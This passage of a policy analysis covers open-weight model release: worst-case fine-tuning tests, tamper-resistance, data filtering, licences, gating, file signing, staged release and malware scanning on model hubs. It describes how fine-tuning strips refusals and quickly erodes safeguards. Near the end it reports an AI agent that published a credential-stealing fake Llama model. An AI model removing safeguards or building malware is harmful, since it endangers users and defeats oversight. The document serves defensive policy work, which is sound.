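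These tests covered a wider range of harms and included more outside testing than OpenAI described for gpt-oss in its worst-case study, but the fine-tuning study seems to have been narrower. The model card describes versions with their refusals suppressed, which corresponds to the first part of OpenAI's method, but mentions no further training in biology or hacking. Suppressing refusals would not reveal any gaps in Inkling that a specialist dataset could fill.

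Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk. This may well be right, given that stronger open models were already available, but the published numbers are not enough to check it. The only safety scores in the model card are the three from StrongREJECT and the two halves of FORTRESS. It has none for dangerous biology, hacking or the fine-tuned versions. For loss of control, it includes only a statement that Inkling was materially below the frontier. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

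For Inkling 2 Small, its next release, Thinking Machines instead held back the weights until outsiders had finished testing the model. The company offered it as a hosted service on November 5 and announced that it intended to publish the weights the following week (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). That left very little time to fix any serious problems the testers found, and a delay would have publicly disappointed people.

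The old assessment would not have been a good substitute for testing the new model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the new model scored 31 on a general index, 18 points above Inkling-Small, which had come out only that summer. An improvement of that size is a good reason to test again, even though the index doesn't measure danger.

### How small increases add up

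Both companies relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that of models already available. This is sensible because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download one with the same abilities. But each model released is then among those the next one is compared with.

Suppose the best public model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous tasks, and developers may release a model if it beats the best public one by no more than 3 points. The first release scores 43 and becomes the best public model, so the second may score 46. If every release scores the maximum allowed, the *n*th scores 40 + 3*n*. The tenth scores 70, which is 30 points above the original model, although every release passed.

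This can happen without any cheating, because the ten models could come from ten developers who each took a small step and measured it honestly. A three-point step is realistic, since gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than its comparison model on the SecureBio tests. Some of the error margins in OpenAI's study were several points wide, so a single step of this size could be indistinguishable from noise.

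Adding a fixed limit to the marginal one would stop the climb. With a ceiling of 50 in the example, the third release would pass at 49 and the fourth would fail at 52. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a dangerous level. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the total increase at intervals. Developers could do this fairly easily by keeping one old model in every comparison, which would show the total increase as well as the latest one.

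The open models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison are already badly out of date. No model in that study made any progress in the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated network attack. The tests are different, so the scores can't be compared directly. But gpt-oss failed largely because it worked poorly as an agent, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their agents. Such improvements can increase the danger from hacking even if nobody trains a model to hack.

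Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities does not necessarily mean more harm, because defenders receive the model too. Defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses, which lets society tolerate a more capable model. Tse and colleagues account for this in their framework by weighing a model's abilities, likely users and conditions of use against society's resilience. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year. On this view, a 30-point rise is a problem only if defences have not kept up.

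*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open models would leave part of the problem unsolved. Researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. However, the provider of such a service can inspect what customers do and cut them off, which weakens this argument for publishing weights.

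The argument from defence is stronger, particularly for software, where a fix can reach many users quickly. It is harder to apply in biology, where protection depends on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also requires evidence that defences are improving fast enough. Thinking Machines, which is sympathetic to the argument, lists how to measure defensive readiness as an open question. Until someone can measure it, a fixed limit is a reasonable precaution, though developers should be willing to raise it when defences improve.

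### What nobody yet knows how to test

The worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling covered only a few of the ways to alter a model. In their list of 16 open problems, Casper and colleagues note that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although other changes can weaken safeguards too. People can remove parts of a model, compress it by rounding its weights, merge it with another model or train a second model to imitate it. A safeguard may withstand one of these changes but fail under another. Many people make such changes for ordinary reasons before they upload a derivative to a hub.

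Testing every possible attack would take too many resources. Even a simple fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, its length and the size of each adjustment to the weights, and nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Researchers also measure the effort of an attack differently, some in training steps and others in computing power or the amount of text, so their results are hard to compare. Some researchers worry that without common tests, developers will add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever test they choose. As of March 2026, they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

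A result that showed how dangerous a model becomes as an attacker spends more would be more useful than a statement that the model passed. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) asks for research on this and offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant. A developer could then report, for example, that an attacker with $100 could remove the model's refusals but would need $100,000 to bring it to expert level in a particular field.

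Making a model resist tampering is even harder than testing it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) judges a defence by two measures of error after an attacker has trained the model. Harmful loss is low when the model fits harmful answers well, and capability loss is low when it still performs well in general. The attacker needs both to be low, because a model that complies with any request but can no longer write coherently is useless. A defence works if it keeps at least one of them high. The attacker chooses the data, the method and the number of training steps, and the paper's main finding is that defences erode when training continues for longer.

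According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them, though their developers often report that they withstand thousands. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a tenfold improvement could still deter almost nobody. "Unlearning" is meant to make a finished model forget something, but Tse and colleagues describe one case in which researchers restored the knowledge by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

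### Filtering the training data

These results have made it more attractive to keep dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker who removes a model's refusals can use any dangerous information it retained from training, but has to train it further to add information that was left out. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, because several studies have found that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than unfiltered ones and perform as well on unrelated tasks.

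In a study by O'Brien and others, which Casper and colleagues cite, filtering dangerous documents out of the training data took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. A likely explanation is that a model can still learn a lot from half of a very large collection. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend heavily on how the developer does it, but developers rarely disclose how much they removed, so it is hard to know what went wrong.

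Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attacking a system requires much the same knowledge as protecting it.

Researchers have recently tried to filter more precisely. Thinking Machines cites a 2026 paper in which Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and word fragments rather than whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering this way did less damage to the model's other abilities than filtering documents did. Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during training and leaves that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

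All these methods are weaker when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Users can connect an open model to any search tool. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model with a browser and relevant documents, because testing it without them would make the filter look more effective than it is.

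### What a hub can add

A hub hosts millions of models and cannot run a million-dollar attack on each one. Casper and colleagues include testing even thousands of models in their list of unsolved problems. But a hub can make existing test results much easier to find, compare and check.

The first step would be a common format for reporting test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a framework that lists what outsiders need to know to interpret tests of chemical and biological ability. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test. But missing details can change what a score means. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss scored either about zero or more than the experts, depending on the version tested. A hub could require anyone reporting a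 safety score to state the model version, whether the tester had removed its refusals, which tools it used and the margin of error.

Hugging Face already has much of what it would need to publish safety test results. In February 2026 it introduced Community Evals, which displays test scores on a model's page and collects them into a leaderboard on the test's page. Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers with close ties to Hugging Face, has developed Every Eval Ever, a common file format for results from different testing programs. Both could be used for safety results as easily as for any others.

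Safety has so far been a small part of these projects. Community Evals launched with MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which all measure general knowledge and reasoning. Neither project requires developers to run a safety test before uploading a model. Developers have an obvious reason to display a good GPQA score, but no such reason to display a result showing that their model has become good at explaining biological weapons.

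Public leaderboards would suit some safety tests better than others. In August 2026, The Next Web reported on an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 far behind the leading closed models on safety. Someone choosing a model for customer service would benefit from seeing that result on the model's page. But ranking models by their ability to help with biological attacks would mostly help people looking for the best one to misuse. For tests of that ability, a hub could show only whether a qualified tester had run them and whether the model stayed below a stated limit.

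Independent reruns would make the displayed scores more trustworthy. Each month, the hub could rerun a few tests on the files it hosts for some of its most downloaded models and mark any result it could not reproduce. This would also catch incorrect scores on derivatives whose uploaders had copied them from the original model.

Reruns find only problems that somebody has thought to test for. Goodfire found that training Ai2's Olmo model on pairs of better and worse answers made it more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction, which a standard test would have caught. But the training also made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and no benchmark tests for that. This second change is harmless enough, but a more serious one could go unnoticed in the same way.

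### Who may publish the findings

Before release, outside testers need the developer's permission to use the model, and the developer can set conditions. METR reviewed the gpt-oss study under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's public account. METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result. However, it removed a reference to differences between how the draft and published versions of the paper explained OpenAI's danger thresholds, because OpenAI considered the drafts confidential.

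The deletion was small, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but it concerned the point on which METR was least satisfied. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to want a review, since an outside report could reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret. But the power to approve a report can influence it even before anyone asks for a change, because a tester who hopes for early access to the next model may avoid displeasing the developer.

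The four organisations that tested Inkling before its release must have had some arrangement too, but no known public record shows whether they could publish their findings without Thinking Machines' consent. Readers have the company's summary of the testing rather than independent reports from the four organisations.

Once the weights are public, anyone can test the model and publish the results without the developer's permission. This testing helps people decide whether to use the model, and it may discourage developers from making claims that outsiders can easily disprove. But by the time it happens, nobody can reverse the release.

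Developers could give outsiders more influence before release without letting them publish dangerous details. The simplest change would be to let testers say, without the developer's approval, whether they finished their work, what they weren't allowed to examine and whether they disagree with the developer's conclusion. METR also suggests that developers share their danger thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them. For gpt-oss, sharing the thresholds would have let METR judge whether the results supported OpenAI's decision.

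## Setting the conditions of release

A developer that publishes a model can set conditions on how people may use it, what they must disclose before they download it and how soon they get the weights. The developer chooses most of these conditions, and the hub provides the labels, forms and settings. The conditions work best on people who get the model from the developer's own page, but a great many people get it elsewhere.

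### Licences and use policies

A licence gives people legal permission to copy, change and share a model. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as surveillance. The developer picks the terms, and the hub shows the name of the licence on the model's page. Neither document physically prevents misuse, but users who want to follow the rules can read them there, and the developer may have grounds for a legal complaint against users who break them.

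Popular models usually have a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit licence for 85% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, but a use policy for only 21%. Licences are less common among less popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found one for 73% of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) counted almost 650,000 licensed models across 1.7 million model pages of all kinds, or about 38%. Roughly 12% of those licensed models had a licence that restricts use, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

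Those open-source licences can undermine a use policy. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the two most common in the top 500, allow use for any purpose, so a separate policy that forbids some purposes contradicts them. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the top 500, but it released most of them under Apache 2.0 and did not mention the policy in their model cards. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without real notice to the user. A developer that wants to restrict use should therefore put the restrictions in the licence and have users accept it. It will still struggle to detect violations on other people's machines.

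### How the terms get lost

Derivative models often lose the terms of the original. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, checked 908,449 Hugging Face models that either derive from another model or have derivatives of their own. Half had a missing, unknown or inconsistent licence. About 13% had failed to carry over restrictive terms from an earlier model. The losses depended on how people had made the derivative:

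| Type of derivative | Originals with no licence | Derivatives with no licence | Cases where a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Compressed model | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Merged model | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |

The percentages in the last column understate how common relabelling is, because they include derivatives of models that had no restrictions to lose. The researchers suspect that developers who have spent a lot on fine-tuning come to think of the result as entirely their own. Others may not know which restrictions their models inherited. One merged Llama model listed three parents but had 19 ancestors, more than most hobbyists will trace, and at least two of them were licensed only for non-commercial use.

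More terms are lost when people build models into software. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. When the model had a licence designed for AI, which often restricts use, the application kept that type of licence in only 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and had a known licence had dropped StarCoder's. These developers have not necessarily broken the model's terms, because an application's licence may be meant to cover only its own code, but their users get no sign that the terms exist.

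Uploaders often fail to meet even the terms of undemanding licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a model to include the text of the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an audit by some of the same researchers, used data from August 2025 and found the full text with only 4.2% of 4,077 models that carried such a label. Major organisations did no better. If uploaders leave out a file that they could copy in seconds, it is not very surprising that they also drop more complicated restrictions.

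### What model cards leave out

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, model cards are meant to inform users of a model's limitations and biases, but developers decide what to include.

Estimates of how many model cards cover safety vary widely. Chae and colleagues found safety-related content in 75% of their top 500. That count is generous because they searched for keywords, so a bare warning that the model "may generate harmful content" would qualify. Erfan and colleagues used a program that sorts the contents of a card into fixed fields, and it found limitations for 17% of models and a safety assessment for 10%. These figures are probably too low, because the program found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas*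 (2025) rated 100 cards for depth and found that many mentioned safety testing, bias and limitations but few described them in any detail, which helps to explain the difference.

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered such matters. Coverage depended instead on the developer, with Meta and Google generally disclosing more than Qwen. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

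*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that model cards get shorter with each generation of derivatives and more often contain phrases such as "automatically generated". Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone has tested its safety since the fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would name the earlier models that shaped the current one, explain its safety training and give test results.

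### Gated access, step by step

Licences and cards rely on people reading them. Gated access at least makes people stop and agree to something before they download a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the process works like this:

1. The developer switches on access requests in the model's settings. They are off by default.
2. The developer chooses automatic approval, which admits everyone who submits the form, or manual approval.
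3. The user logs in and agrees to share a username and email address. The developer can add questions, for instance about the user's employer, country or intended use, and a box to tick for the terms.
4. Under manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each person. It can download a list of applicants with their names, usernames, email addresses, time of request and status.
5. Accepted users can download the files while logged in. A script needs an access token tied to the user's account.
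6. The developer can withdraw anyone's access at any time. This stops further downloads from the page but does not delete the files that the person already has.

The documentation mentions no check that the answers are true. With automatic approval, then, the gate is really a sign-in sheet.

To get Meta's Llama models through Hugging Face, for example, users fill in their details, accept the licence and wait for a review that can take up to a few days, as described in Meta's *Hugging Face* guide. On Meta's own site, users enter their legal name, date of birth, country, organisation and job title in the form *Request Access to Llama Models*. Researchers and government bodies can email Meta a detailed request to do something the terms prohibit, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

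A user approved by Meta could upload an ungated copy of Llama 4 to another account, and this may be legal. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* allows people to redistribute the model if they include the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama". The agreement applies to anyone who uses the model, whether or not they clicked "I Accept", but it does not require redistributors to gate their copies. People who download the ungated copy will not appear in Meta's list of applicants, and Meta cannot reject them. The copy also stays online if Meta withdraws the first user's access.

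Such copies are easy to find. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, from November 2024, a user waiting for access to Llama 3.1 and 3.2 learned from another user that the company Unsloth had posted ungated versions. Repackaged models are also popular in general. Longpre and colleagues found that the LM Studio community account, which repackages other developers' models, received 16.4% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, more than any original developer, including DeepSeek with 9.6%.

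Gates therefore do little to stop someone determined to misuse a model, while burdening honest users. In August 2026, a user who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reconsider its refusal to provide an image model for robotics research (hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). Refused applicants may not learn why they were refused. A Stanford laboratory that requires ethics training for access to its medical models complained in *Gated Models*, a forum thread from December 2025, that applicants could not see its reasons for rejecting them. Gating seems better suited to models like the laboratory's, which have a small group of users whose employers can hold them to the rules, than to a model meant for millions.

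Meta has moved towards simpler terms for its newer open models. It released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. It probably is an improvement for developers who had to work out what those licences allowed, but Meta has also given up a legal means of objecting to misuse.

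### Verified accounts and signed files

People also need to know that a model comes from the developer named on the page. A verified account, whose owner's identity the hub has checked, helps users avoid an impostor who uploads a tampered model under a name like Meta's. If hubs verified downloaders too, developers could have more confidence in the answers on their access forms, but users would have to hand over more personal data. Verification fails if someone steals the account's password. It also does not make the owner's models safe, because a person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result under their real name.

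Signed files allow a more precise check. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each of the model's files, and the developer signs the set of hashes with a secret key. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signature. If anyone has changed a single number in the weights, the hashes will not match the signature.

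Nvidia reports that it signs every version of the models hosted in its own catalogue, and Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically during upload. A signature is useful only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up this check by hand when their systems download a model. A hub could make signatures more useful by having its download software check them by default.

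A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the model is safe, because the maker of an uncensored model can sign it just as easily. Signing would help most with compressed copies, which users often get from strangers. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches and the user has to trust whoever signed the new version.

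### Staged release

Staged release widens access to a model in steps, each of which should be taken only when the evidence supports it. For a model that is good at hacking, the main purpose is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have their own copies. The developer runs the early stages, and the hub usually joins at the end to distribute the weights. Thinking Machines suggests first vetting defenders, offering the model through a monitored API, and letting customers fine-tune it on the company's servers.

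A hypothetical developer has a new model that finds software flaws as well as the best closed models and better than any open one. The developer starts with a trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders the model before other people can use it.

| Date | Who can use the model |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Vetted defenders |
| March 1, 2027 | Paying customers, through a service that the developer monitors |
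| June 1, 2027 | Anyone, because the developer publishes the weights |

Defenders have the model to themselves for 59 days. From March, attackers can try to misuse the service, but the developer can monitor for this and ban them. The defenders' head start over people with private copies lasts until somebody publishes weights of similar ability. If rival open models trail by seven months, none will match this one until August 1, so the developer's own release on June 1 ends the head start after 151 days. Waiting until August would extend it to 212 days. If rivals trail by only four months, one of them will catch up on May 1, ending the head start after 120 days, and the developer gains little by holding its weights back for another month.

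Only part of the 120 days can go to finding and repairing flaws. If vetting and setup take 30 days and users need 45 days to install the fixes, 45 days remain. Shortening vetting by a day would add as much time for this work as delaying the release by a day. The choice of defenders also matters, because a programme limited to large security companies would miss the volunteers who maintain much of the software that everyone uses.

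These lengths are realistic for a model at the frontier, since about five months separated the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview from the finding that GLM-5.3 could also build exploits. Staging does much less for a model that trails the frontier, because defenders and attackers may already have something as good. Thinking Machines planned to wait a week between hosting Inkling 2 Small and publishing its weights, which would not have been enough time to fix the world's software. Meta has also separated hosting a model from publishing its weights. In August 2026, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that open weights for Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model than Muse Glimmer, were still to come.

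An announced date is awkward to miss, so a company would do better to say in advance which findings from the earlier stages would delay the release of the weights.

### Should hubs require safety tests or documentation?

No open model hub is publicly known to require safety testing or safety documentation before it lists a model. Two of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had no model card in January 2026, and the risk sections in the site's model card template are optional. Some curated catalogues are stricter. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Microsoft requires a security scan and a safe file format before a customer can import a Hugging Face model into its Azure cloud service. These conditions protect the customer's computers from malicious files but do not address whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

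The case for requiring disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has not worked very well, even after years. Popularity does not lead to better documentation, so waiting for users to demand it is unlikely to help. Developers want their models listed, so the hub has some influence over them when they upload. A rule for everyone would also prevent careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones by saving time and money on documentation.

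The strongest objection is the cost. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 model pages created on Hugging Face in 2025, or about 3,100 a day. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the hub would need nearly 200 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Testing would cost much more. Thinking Machines used four outside organisations to test Inkling, and a student who has trained a small model to recognise birdsong could not do the same. Small developers might stop sharing their work or move to a hub with no such rule, leaving large companies with an even greater share of the field. A documentation rule would cost less, but it could lead to much more automatically generated text.

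A narrower rule could avoid most of these costs. Only about 3% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot had more than 100 downloads, so a hub could ask for documentation once a model passed a threshold like that. But by then people would already have copies. For the most dangerous abilities, it would be better to require a test report at upload, but only for new models that nearly match or surpass the best open ones. The few organisations that can train such a model can afford the tests.

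Makers of derivatives could name the original model, describe what they changed and say whether anyone has tested its safety since. The hub could fill in the original's licence automatically and ask uploaders who change it to explain why. These steps would take an honest uploader a few minutes and would probably prevent many of the losses that Han and colleagues found. They would not stop someone who trains a small model for fraud and describes it as a writing assistant.

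## Screening uploads and removing models

Documentation rules work only if uploaders tell the truth, so a hub also has to examine what they upload. Some files contain malicious code that runs when someone loads them and may, for instance, steal the passwords on the computer. The model inside these files may be worthless or missing. Other uploads contain a model that works as its page describes, and the harm comes from what people do with it. Malware scanners can find many files of the first kind because they can inspect the malicious code. They can't detect that a model is good at writing ransomware, because its weights look much like any other model's, so people have to decide whether the hub should host it.

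### Why opening a model file can run code

Model weights are only numbers, but some of the file formats used to save them can also carry malicious code. Pickle, a format from the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction that connects the computer to a remote server, and it will run before the user has given the model any input. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, the software that many developers use to build models, and advises people to load models from uploaders they trust. Newer versions of PyTorch block such instructions unless the user changes a setting.

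Other formats have similar weaknesses. JFrog (2025), a software security company, lists several TensorFlow formats that can run code when someone loads the model or uses it to make predictions. In GGUF, a common format for compressed models, an attacker can plant code that runs while the model is in use.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format so that model files would contain no code to run. A safetensors file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the blocks of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. A program that loads the file only has to put them into memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported a favourable security review, and safetensors is now the default format on the hub. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (*Safetensors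 is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The project's two core maintainers still lead the work, but Hugging Face no longer owns the trademark or the code repository. Safetensors may be the most useful safety measure a hub has produced, because it rules out a whole type of attack without anyone having to recognise each new example.

But it protects only the weights. Many models come with Python files they need to run, which can contain any code. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to load models, is supposed to ask for consent before it fetches such files. In September 2026 the CERT Coordination Center warned in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that some versions saved one kind of file to the user's disk before asking. The library still waited for consent before running the file, but it kept the file even if the user refused,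 and a later model might load it. No fix was available when the warning was published.

Converting old models to the safetensors format can also create a security risk. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security company, showed that an attacker could impersonate the automated account that offers safetensors versions of other people's models. The attacker could then propose malicious changes under a name that model owners trusted.

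### How Hugging Face scans files

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file with Cisco's antivirus program, ClamAV, each time someone uploads or changes it. Under a partnership with Hugging Face, Cisco adapted ClamAV to detect dangerous code in common model formats as well as ordinary malware. Other security companies have added their own checks, most recently VirusTotal (2025), whose results Hugging Face began to display in October 2025.

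| Scanner | Provider | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Cisco | Checks every public file for malware and for dangerous code in common model formats |
| Picklescan | Hugging Face, with Microsoft | Compares the functions that a pickle file calls with a list of dangerous ones |
| Guardian | Protect AI, since October 2024 | Flags code that could run, whatever its purpose |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog, since March 2025 | Extracts the code and analyses what it would do |
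| VirusTotal | VirusTotal, since October 2025 | Shows VirusTotal's findings and links to a full public report |

No contract for any of these arrangements is publicly known, so outsiders can see the scan results but not who pays for the scanning or how long the companies must continue it.

When a scanner flags a file, Hugging Face usually leaves it up with a warning. Visitors see a label beside the file and a message on the page, and the owner sees advice to remove the file. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) criticises this reliance on labels and argues that people who download models have little or no protection. The criticism is fair, particularly because programs download many models automatically, so nobody may see the warning.

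The security companies offer stronger protection, but mostly to paying customers. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian's customers, JFrog has a product that stops the download of high-risk models, and Cisco's customers can block them on their own networks. Users who don't buy these products get only a label. The scans give the companies data and advertise their products, which helps explain why they scan millions of files for a hub whose users pay them nothing. They would lose some business if Hugging Face blocked dangerous files for everyone.

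### What the published counts measure

The largest published count comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. By April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (May 2026) still used the same numbers, and no newer total is publicly known.

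The 51,700 figure counts risky files, whether or not they are malicious, because Guardian treats any code that can run as unsafe. Protect AI defends this approach by pointing out that attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless.

JFrog examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged that more than 96% were false alarms. Many contained a common Python function that looks up part of a program by name, which is used in attacks but also in ordinary image-recognition models.

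JFrog was introducing a rival scanner at the time, so it had an interest in making the existing ones look bad. But Hugging Face accepts the general point, noting in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. People who see that label on a model they have used for years without trouble are likely to ignore it the next time.

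### Why most alarms are false

A malware scanner, like a content classifier, produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a hub's 3 million models are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 2,850 models and wrongly flag about 30,000. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
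|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Harmless | 29,970 | 2,967,030 | 2,997,000 |
| Total | 32,820 | 2,967,180 | 3,000,000 |

About 9% of the alarms (2,850 of 32,820) are real. In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless files that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

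By this formula, reducing false alarms would increase the proportion of flagged files that are malicious far more than catching the remaining attacks would. If the scanner still caught 95% of malicious files but flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, the proportion would rise to about 49%. Catching every malicious file while still flagging 1% of harmless ones would raise it only slightly, to 9.1%. JFrog's approach of examining the code before judging it therefore makes sense, as long as the extra leniency does not let more attacks through.

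Having people check the alarms before the hub deletes anything might be practical. At the same rates, the roughly 3,100 model pages that developers created on Hugging Face each day in 2025 would produce about 34 alarms a day, three of them real. If each check took ten minutes, one person could get through them in under six hours. The actual workload would be larger because owners keep changing their files and some code takes much longer to understand, but it would still require far fewer reviewers than reading every model card. Hugging Face could hold back flagged files until someone had checked them, at least for new accounts.

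### Attacks that the scanners missed

In an early survey of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code, of which Hugging Face's scans had left 1,347 unmarked. These files were risky but not necessarily attacks. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two definitely hostile models that none of the scanners had flagged. Heise online reported that each gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged them just after the malicious part. Picklescan could not read them properly, but a computer loading them would still run the instructions before the damage.

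The models looked like a trial of the technique. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them, and Picklescan can now check broken files, according to *nullifAI*, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation record of the attack.

Scanners have continued to miss malware in 2026. On March 30, researchers found a malicious file posing as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. It was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, but it had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records that every scanner either reported no issue or had not finished. A simple check that the file was large enough to be Qwen2 would have caught it.

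In May, an impostor copied the page of an OpenAI privacy tool almost word for word and added instructions to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). All but ten of the accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository* describes an earlier impersonation, a fake 23andMe model that people downloaded thousands of times.

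ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports JFrog's discovery that, by November, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had published a fake Llama model designed to steal login details. The agent tested the model on its own machine and exposed its own passwords. Five hours later, the same account posted another model, which had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

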